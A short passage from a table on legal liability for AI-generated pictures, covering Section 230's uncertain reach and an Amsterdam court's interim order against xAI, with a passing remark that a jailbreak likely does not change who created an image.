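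| Section 230 | Nobody; it protects services from claims over other people's content | The test is who created the picture, and a jailbreak probably changes little | Unsettled for generated pictures |
| Amsterdam court order | xAI | The court did not accept that misuse by others excused the company | Interim order of March 2026 |
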